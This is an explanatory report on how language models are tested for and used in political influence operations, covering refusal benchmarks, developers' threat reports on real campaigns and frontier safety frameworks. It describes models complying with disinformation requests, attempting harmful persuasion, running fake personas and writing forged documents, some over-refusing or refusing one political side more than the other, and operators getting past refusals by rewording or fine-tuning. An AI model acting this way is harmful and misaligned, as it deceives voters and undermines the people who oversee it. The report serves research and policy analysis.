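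| What the prompt asks for | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|
| Opening of a news article | 400 |
| Profile text for a social media account | 200 |
| Post complaining about the news | 800 |
| Reply agreeing with such a post | 800 |

The researchers tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into refusals, soft refusals (which avoid the purpose of the request without openly declining), incoherent answers and compliant ones. On 100 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it correctly classified 96% of the refusals and 86% of the rest.

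Most models complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. Across all 13 models, explicit refusals made up 12.4% of the answers about MPs and 6.8% of those about voting. Soft refusals were more common, at 17.5% and 21.4% respectively. But the five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers, so many of these probably reflect inability rather than safety training. A real operator would try to get around refusals, but the researchers did not.

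No stage was a reliable obstacle. When the stages were ranked by how often each of the three models refused the voting prompts, the median correlation between the models' rankings was zero. This measure is rough with only four stages, but it suggests that an operator refused at one stage could often have switched to another model.

All three models were also much more likely to refuse when the text was supposed to come from a right-wing person. They refused more often to write about female MPs than male ones, and about Labour MPs than Conservatives.

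Williams and colleagues conclude that the models that refused malicious prompts also refused benign ones. This is true of Llama 2 and Gemma, but Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious prompts without refusing any benign ones. According to the published version of the paper (2025), models refused some benign prompts because they lacked up-to-date information, not for safety reasons. The benign prompts asked only for election information, so DisElect can't show whether a model would refuse an honest campaigner who wants help writing a post.

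### Whether readers noticed

In a second study, 2,340 people in Britain judged whether texts from the same four stages came from a person or an AI. Each participant saw texts from one model mixed with an equal number of human ones. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the AI's texts as human more than half the time on average. The highest rates were 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both above the rate for the human texts.

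Across all models, participants on average took 53% of left-wing texts about an MP to be human-written, compared with 48% of right-wing texts about an MP and 44% of texts giving a false local voting date. Some of this gap arose because the right-wing and voting texts included a few refusals, which participants easily recognised as AI-written.

Spotting AI text is probably harder on a real social media feed, where people aren't looking for it and don't see 15 examples from one model together. But the human texts came from another research team, and experienced propagandists might have written more convincing ones. The study also didn't measure whether anyone believed the claims.

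All of these models are now several generations old. Newer models in the study generally passed as human more often, so current models should pass at least as often. The refusal results are a much worse guide to whether current models would refuse.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic tests its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, based on how people use Claude. The legitimate ones include requests for campaign content, which DisElect lacked. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones.

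These scores are nearly perfect, but they don't prove that failures are extremely rare. A model that declines all 300 harmful requests could still fail on as many as 1% of similar requests (the upper end of a 95% interval).

Operators can also approach a harmful request gradually. In April, Anthropic's simulated conversations about influence operations produced appropriate responses 90% of the time from Sonnet 4.6 and 94% from Opus 4.7. In July, Anthropic introduced a new suite of 12 scenarios, including psychological targeting of voters and turning fabricated election claims into viral content. A simulated user escalates step by step. Each scenario runs ten times with different users and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations. The September results were:

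| Model | Appropriate responses without a system prompt | Appropriate responses on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 on claude.ai) | 90% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 91% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 93% | Not available |

The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so the test can't reliably rank these models. Claude.ai's system prompt (its standing instructions) made no clear difference here, but in conversations about suicide and self-harm it raised Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate responses from 60% to 94%.

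A 90% score means that about 12 of the 120 conversations went wrong, but Anthropic doesn't publish scores for each scenario, so readers can't tell how the failures were distributed. If one scenario failed all ten times, an operator could rely on getting that kind of help. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of failure, an operator who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The provider might close the operator's account before the tenth attempt, which a test of the model alone can't show.

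A refusal can also contain useful information. In one conversation, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined every time, but in doing so it described how someone could make such a list. A test that only counted refusals would have missed this.

### Willingness to persuade

DisElect and most of Anthropic's election requests ask a model to produce something for a campaign. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will themselves try to talk someone into a belief or an act. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and extreme violence. The tested model is told to persuade a person, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing. A grader model decides whether each message attempts to persuade, regardless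 of whether it works. The grader agreed with the majority verdict of three researchers 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.66).

GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with extreme acts. But when told to persuade another person to commit such acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. A developer that tests only requests for direct help could miss this problem.

Newer models differ widely in how often they attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of extreme harms. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time with its reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time. All three newer models now have successors, but the differences between Gemini releases still show that one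 model's refusals are weak evidence that the next model will refuse.

The extreme topics have little to do with trams, but the controversial ones are closer. Most of the models in the 2025 paper tried to persuade people on nearly all of the controversial topics. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people have good reasons to want help arguing about them, and the test doesn't involve fake identities.

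Conspiracy theories are more clearly a problem, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote them only 15% to 20% of the time. In a small student project from January 2026, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models (which anyone can download) tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. Small models' safety training also worked less well in Uzbek, so results in English may overstate how often a model would refuse in other languages.

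### Requests that look like ordinary marketing

Suppose the tram company asks a model to summarise residents' complaints, draft a leaflet for shopkeepers and write ten short posts about roadworks in different voices. An honest residents' group could send the same requests. The deception comes later, when the company publishes the posts from fake accounts, and the model may never see that step. If the model has no other information, it can't refuse the company while helping the residents' group.

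Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem in DisElect, where one of the four claims about MPs is only that the MP has approved a nuclear power station. They don't argue that models should refuse every prompt in the test, and instead suggest that providers look for patterns of misuse across many requests. A provider might notice that one customer has asked for forty sets of posts in forty voices, even if each request looks innocent.

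This also helps explain the near-perfect scores on Anthropic's 600 prompts. A model can decline every harmful request and accept every legitimate one only if the wording distinguishes them, so the set probably contains few ambiguous requests. Anthropic describes some ambiguous cases separately. When a user asked for posts from several fictional people reacting to a debate, Opus 5 declined because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Somebody preparing a media literacy lesson might have wanted the same posts. Mythos 5.1 found a better compromise when a novelist asked for a scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places. It wrote the scene but left out the script of the call.

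### The cost to honest campaigners

Even a small rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people, because honest users greatly outnumber operators. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 1,000 requests for posts in several voices comes from an influence operation. A model that refuses 90% of the requests from operations and 5% of the rest would refuse about 55 honest requests for every dishonest one.

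Anthropic's rate of mistaken refusals is far lower than 5%, but it covers only requests that Anthropic's policy allows. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists personalised targeting and vote solicitation among the uses Anthropic prohibits. OpenAI prohibits microtargeting but allows campaign work that a person directs. A volunteer who supports the tram might want one letter for pensioners and another for parents, both signed with the volunteer's own name. If a policy forbids such letters, a test based on that policy would count a refusal to write them as a success.

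A model that refuses one political side more often than the other could also affect an election without anyone misusing it. In DisElect, some models wrote posts for left-wing campaigners but not for right-wing ones. Anthropic checks for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and the share of prompts refused fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. These results are encouraging, but another Claude model graded the answers, and the test doesn't compare responses to malicious requests as DisElect did.

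### Models that people can alter

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which can remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. A refusal test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how much refusals would hinder a determined operator.

Extra training can make commercial models refuse less too. Kowal and colleagues altered GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for training custom versions of its models. The original refused 9% to 39% of the extreme requests, depending on the kind of harm, and the altered version refused at most 2%. A provider can monitor such a service and shut it down, but nobody can do this when people train a downloaded model on their own computers.

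Many operators wouldn't need to alter anything. The four small models in Olejnik's experiment never refused to play a political persona. Switching to an open-weight model such as Llama 3 can also be cheap. Williams and colleagues estimated that 300 news articles would cost about $0.30 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and about $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine, so an operator would have paid less than $9 extra if Gemini had refused every request.

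The value of a refusal therefore depends on the operator's best alternative. Suppose the strongest commercial model could run the tram campaign with four hours of human help. If an altered open-weight model would need 40 hours, the commercial model's refusal adds 36 hours of work for the company. If the open-weight model would need only five, the refusal adds one hour. Testers can estimate this difference by measuring what both models can do with their refusals removed.

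## What have real operations used language models for?

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

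In cases like this, models mostly wrote, translated and did office work, while people chose the goals and controlled the accounts or media that reached the audience. Few of the operations seem to have reached many real people, but most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models the operators used.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. They usually find it partway through, don't know what its operators wanted, and can't poll its audience. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed measuring how far a message spreads from where the operator first planted it, which is easier to observe.

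| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the starting community |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

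The campaign would be in Category One if the tram company's own accounts were the only ones sharing its posts. It would reach Category Four if a newspaper quoted one of the fake neighbours.

A high category doesn't mean an operation worked. The Internet Research Agency's two Houston rallies put it in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others.

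### A service with 100 personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude created the personas, kept them consistent and wrote their replies. It also handled part of the delivery by deciding whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The operator ran the service and pursued the clients' political aims, which included supporting or undermining European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025).

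Anthropic says the operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that none of its content went viral. "Engaged with" may only mean that the fake accounts liked or replied to real people's posts, so the figure doesn't show how many people responded. The lack of viral posts is weak evidence of failure, because the operator was aiming for sustained engagement rather than viral posts.

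### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The categories below are Anthropic's own.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Most of the planning, talking points, broadcasting | Four |
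| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Set up the sites and accounts, chose the slant | Two |
| Turkish company selling an election platform in Malaysia | Built voter targeting and software for about 1,000 fake accounts | Chose targets, sought customers | Two |
| Russian state media desks | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | Editing, publishing, broadcasting | None given |
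| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Set the doctrine, ran and paid for distribution | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, false stories, image prompts | One person set up an automated system | Three |
| Iranian opposition network | Profiles of people in Iran, posts, live chats as a real activist | A committee approved material, managers reviewed it | Two |
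| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Topics, talking points, hashtags | One |
| Campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, fake human rights reports, UN testimony, profiles of politicians | Set the doctrine, funded about 300 fake accounts | Three |

Dividing audiences into groups matters more in these operations than in the research literature, where few studies test it. The Malaysian platform used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The Iranian opposition network collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic doesn't say whether either grouping made the messages more effective.

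Operators also gave Claude work outside the six stages. In the Central African Republic, it wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, wrote the criteria the operators used to score staff articles, and recommended whom to fire. This work would otherwise require office staff, so a model can help an operation considerably even if it writes no posts.

None of the nine campaigns resembled the unassisted ones in Anthropic's simulation. The Bangladeshi campaign came closest. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, and a second program could schedule videos months in advance. But the operator had set the topics and built the system, and none of the case studies describes Claude changing a campaign's strategy in response to public reaction. None of the nine campaigns used Fable or Mythos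 models, so they don't show what operators could do with Anthropic's strongest models.

Claude's refusals changed what some operators did but didn't stop them. Claude wouldn't name real people as militants for the Russian-run operation, which wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, the operator reworded refused requests in milder language and kept building.

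Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the network's own accounts. Content reached the most real people through state media, which already had an audience. Even there, the only exact match Anthropic found for one Moldovan operator's output was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

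The categories are only roughly comparable. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three even though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. Under Nimmo's definition, an operation that uses several platforms but doesn't spread more widely is Category Two. Anthropic rated the Central African operation Category Four partly because it broadcast on a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created, although local news outlets also carried its material. The Iranian opposition network also had its own television and radio, but Anthropic rated it Category Two.

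### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024. In May of that year, it linked Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network, to a website that attacked Chinese dissidents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including scams and cyberattacks as well as influence operations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reported that by October 2025, operators were mostly adding AI to their existing tools rather than designing new workflows around it. Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases go further and involve shared agents that keep their instructions between sessions.

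The user who asked about Takaichi mainly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but it found posts that matched several of the claims. The user also mentioned a website with the same unusual name as the one OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024.

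The user's own figures suggest that the posts did badly. The unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment of dissidents may have done more damage, because the user claimed that some had lost followers or stopped posting, effects that a count of shares wouldn't measure.

Three other operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report did better outside their own networks:

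- "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. ChatGPT wrote and translated articles and comments, while people ran the Facebook pages. Typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites published some of the articles, so OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four.
- "No Bell" used ChatGPT to write about African politics. A manager gave the user detailed edits, and African news sites published articles under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist. OpenAI gave it the same rating.
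- "Fish Food" supplied posts to accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. OpenAI rated it at the top of Category Three.

"Fish Food" also allows a rare comparison of reach between posts whose text came from the same source. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six different accounts each posted one of them. An account with over 600,000 followers got the most views, over 150,000, and one with 827 followers got the fewest, 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets with different wording can't prove this, but they show that tweets from the same model and prompt can get very different numbers of views. For the tram company, access to one popular local account might help more than a better model.

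OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments, make images and edit work reports. They chose the themes themselves and apparently ran the accounts. OpenAI found little engagement and rated the activity Category One. Outside confirmation would be especially useful because OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres and believes related accounts were attacking the company.

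In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting it, but most of the operation's work was not writing these posts. The institute's website had an invented index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

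### A propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports rarely show what an operation was like before it used AI, but *Generative propaganda* does so for DC Weekly, the Russian-backed site whose articles remained as persuasive after it adopted AI. Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets, such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. After that, it used a model to rewrite articles from sources such as Fox News and Russian state media to fit its politics. Instructions accidentally left in some articles show that the operators also had the model score stories for importance, probably to help them decide what to publish.

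Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues left out a two-month lull just before the switch; including it would have made the increase look bigger. They still can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

They also report a wider range of topics, but their main measure, the average number of topics per article, doesn't quite show this. A site could start covering ten new subjects without changing that average, as long as each article covered only one. The new sources and the shift towards crime, guns and international news are better evidence.

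The finding on persuasiveness comes from 880 Americans and only 10 articles from each period. The older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, so the finding compares AI rewriting with copying, not with original writing by the site's staff.

DC Weekly was most successful at spreading invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the AI-written articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper, so that stories like this would seem credible. They don't claim that AI caused the yacht story to spread.

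### The GoLaxy documents

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more automated system. Brett Goldstein and Benson released them through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents* (a different Goldstein wrote about automated influence operations in 2023). According to Lawfare, the company's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Such a system would cover audience research, message tailoring and accounts.

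Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy also allegedly used AI personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to defend Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. Axios couldn't verify the documents behind these claims. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports that GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals.

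The two alleged campaigns are weak evidence about current language models. Axios lists DeepSeek's reasoning model among GoLaxy's tools, but DeepSeek released its first reasoning model after both events. The profiles also don't show that GoLaxy sent those politicians anything or influenced them.

A private company could plausibly do this work for the Chinese state. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes private firms as an established part of China's censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

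### Why threat reports are a biased sample

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI learned about the Chinese unit's use of local models only because somebody pasted reports about it into ChatGPT. An operator who used only a downloaded model would not appear in any developer's records.

Developers also see some stages of an operation better than others. Anthropic can watch an operator plan and write, but it can't see what happens after the campaign goes live. This is partly why writing is so prominent in these reports. A social media platform would see more of the accounts and delivery, and less of the planning.

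Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases to publish, so the published cases aren't a random sample even of the operations developers catch. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show what they would have achieved otherwise.

A company's reports could understate how often influence operations succeed if it catches failures more often than successes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 operations use the company's models and 20 reach a large audience. If the company catches half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, it finds 40 failures and 2 successes. Readers would conclude that about 5% of operations succeed, when the true figure is 20%. Reports could also overstate the success rate, because widely seen operations attract investigators. Anthropic began its Central African investigation after a tip from researchers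 who had been studying Wagner.

Outsiders can correct some of this, but their own information is limited. Wanless (2020) points out in *On Disinformation* that knowledge of influence operations came largely from social media companies' data. More recently, Axios reported that the FBI, the State Department and America's cybersecurity agency had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations.

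Daepp (2025) and eight colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way AI had an impact. Threat reports focus on hidden operations, so they would leave out much of the open use of AI.

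The reports discussed here also end too early to cover the final weeks before the American midterm elections in November 2026. OpenAI's data-centre case shows that Chinese operators were targeting an issue in those elections months beforehand, but not whether anyone used a model to influence the vote.

### Two explanations for low engagement

One explanation for the low engagement is that AI adds little to an operation's reach. It makes text cheaper to produce, but operators already had plenty of text. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency's 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week. Spamouflage had hundreds of accounts by 2020, and Nimmo found that all the reactions to its posts came from the network itself. The anti-Takaichi posts, which resembled Spamouflage's, did little better in 2025, although the operators had access to AI. The "Fish Food" tweets and DC Weekly's unchanged persuasiveness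 also fit this explanation.

The other explanation is that successful operations go unseen. A careful operator might use a downloaded model, post from established accounts and never come to a developer's attention. Some operations don't need a large audience. The Iranian opposition network that impersonated an activist in private chats could have influenced dozens of people without changing its Breakout category. The Emirati operation wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where the audience that mattered was small.

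The first explanation has better support for mass posting from new accounts, because several independent cases fit it and even the Chinese unit's internal figures were poor. For private conversations and work aimed at a few officials, public engagement is very weak evidence either way. Operators can also benefit despite low engagement, since a model that saves them staff is useful even if their audience stays the same size.

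A social media platform could test these explanations better than a model developer can. It could investigate a random sample of political accounts, including popular ones, instead of only those that seem suspicious. It could then compare the reach of fake accounts that use AI with that of fake accounts that don't, after matching them by age and number of followers. This would miss private messages on other services, but it would find successful operations that nobody had suspected.

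## Where do developers and regulators set the line?

AI companies found most of the influence operations in their threat reports by monitoring customers already using their models. They disagree about whether to also test models before release for the ability to plan and run such operations, and about how much of that ability would be dangerous. Google DeepMind has defined a dangerous level and tests for it, while Anthropic has two tiers based largely on how much of a campaign a model can run. OpenAI dropped its persuasion levels in 2025, then restored manipulation as a risk category in 2026 without levels.

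A model could run all forty fake neighbours for the tram company without coming close to the level that OpenAI used to have or the one that Google DeepMind still has.

### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, according to the definition Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model still rated high after safeguards, or keep developing one still rated critical.

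OpenAI's tests included three that compared models with people or set them against other models:

- In the ChangeMyView test, raters scored replies to posts from the Reddit forum, and OpenAI calculated how often the model's reply beat a person's.
- In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get another model to hand over money.
- In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself.

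None of these tests measured whether a person changed their mind. The first relied on raters' impressions, which are a poor guide to real persuasion, and the other two used a model as the victim. The tests also couldn't show that a model had reached the critical level. A model that beats 90% of forum replies argues well, but even beating all of them wouldn't show that it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

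### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its *Preparedness Framework* in the second version, published in April 2025. It said the framework was only for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion didn't fit. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society, such as standards for recording where content came from. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

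The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a realistic threat that would cause harm on that scale. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI didn't go through these criteria for persuasion, and it isn't obvious whether persuasion meets some of them.

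Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. No known influence operation that used a language model has come close to causing thousands of deaths. An operation that changed who governs a large country might lead to harm on that scale, but investigators could probably never show that it had changed the result.

Whether influence operations count as a new harm is harder to judge. OpenAI counts a harm as new if the same kind of attacker couldn't have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Governments could already run large operations then by paying hundreds of staff. A model that let three people do the same work would arguably create a new risk, even if the posts were no better.

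The evidence on the last criterion is mixed. Most of the attitude change in experiments fades within months, and people can rebut a false story. But an election result usually stands for years, even if the public later learns about the fake accounts.

Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also objected that OpenAI hadn't even made it a "research category", its label for risks that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. This objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI uses that label partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and persuasion fits that description well.

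Other reactions were more mixed. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). This change matters for persuasion because extra training made a small Llama model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

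### The category returns without a level

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, and said its earlier *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference.

OpenAI has put manipulation back on its list of risks but set no tiers for it, so no test result would put a model over a threshold. By comparison, it set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and said that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand.

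Microsoft similarly added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, but said it was still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. For now, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and examines those that do well more closely. This screening could miss a persuasive model, because training after the initial stage affects persuasiveness more than model size does. Microsoft plans to replace the screening with more direct tests as these improve.

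### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind tested persuasion on people before it had set a capability level for it. Phuong and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.0 models try to befriend participants, talk them into false beliefs, persuade them to donate to charity, and get them to take actions such as clicking a link. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

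In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the current version (2026), published in April, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

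The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how Google DeepMind applies its framework. In a study of 610 people in Britain, some talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with ordinary arguments. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, which is set below the level itself to give early warning. The company later published a much larger study with a similar design.

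The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that manipulation hadn't improved. At most 421 people talked to each model. With 421 per model, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The report also doesn't state the alert threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was.

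Google DeepMind also counted manipulative techniques in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when simply asked to help. The company gave this result less weight because the level concerns what a model can achieve, and the extra techniques didn't seem to make the model more effective.

Newer Gemini models are much stronger, but manipulation still doesn't seem to be among Google's main concerns. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the summary of that model's safety report, in which Google couldn't rule out that the model was approaching three capability levels, for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight.

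If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have it reviewed before release. The company also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend stricter security, reasoning that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other risks and that society can defend itself.

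The reviewers can also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Small open models are already good at persuasion, so a model could reach the level for persuasion and face few new restrictions.

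The April version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the think tank GovAI. These levels cover weapons and evading oversight, but not manipulation. A model that could cheaply run hundreds of ordinary influence operations might therefore do significant harm without reaching any of the framework's levels.

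### xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

xAI tests for manipulation, but only with MakeMeSay. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model had 15 turns to get an older, smaller Grok model to say the codeword, and lost if its opponent guessed the word. It won 8% of games, down from 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly on a particularly simple test.

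That conclusion is weaker because the game doesn't closely resemble the large disinformation campaigns xAI says it is worried about. Tricking a chatbot into saying a word is a different skill from changing a voter's mind. The fall in the score is also a reason for doubt, because Grok 4.20 matched or beat Grok 4 on nearly all of the other dangerous-capability tests in the card. The game may therefore depend on something other than general ability.

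Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation. This gap is notable because Meta has released the weights of many of its models and can't monitor people who run them on their own computers.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory included persuasion and manipulation in a 2025 risk assessment of leading models. This shows that Chinese researchers take the risk seriously, but it is not evidence that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba test their own models for it before release.

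### What the law covers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess in their most capable models. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because it includes attempts aimed at decision-makers, an operation like the Emirati one at the UN Human Rights Council could count even though its audience was small.

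Companies that sign the Code have to analyse the risk, including by evaluating the model, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The Code doesn't specify a score or success rate that counts as dangerous, so each company sets its own threshold. OpenAI's preference for monitoring may be hard to reconcile with the duty to evaluate models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

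METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code. The framework defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or "society at large". Under this definition, an operation that corrupted a national election could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

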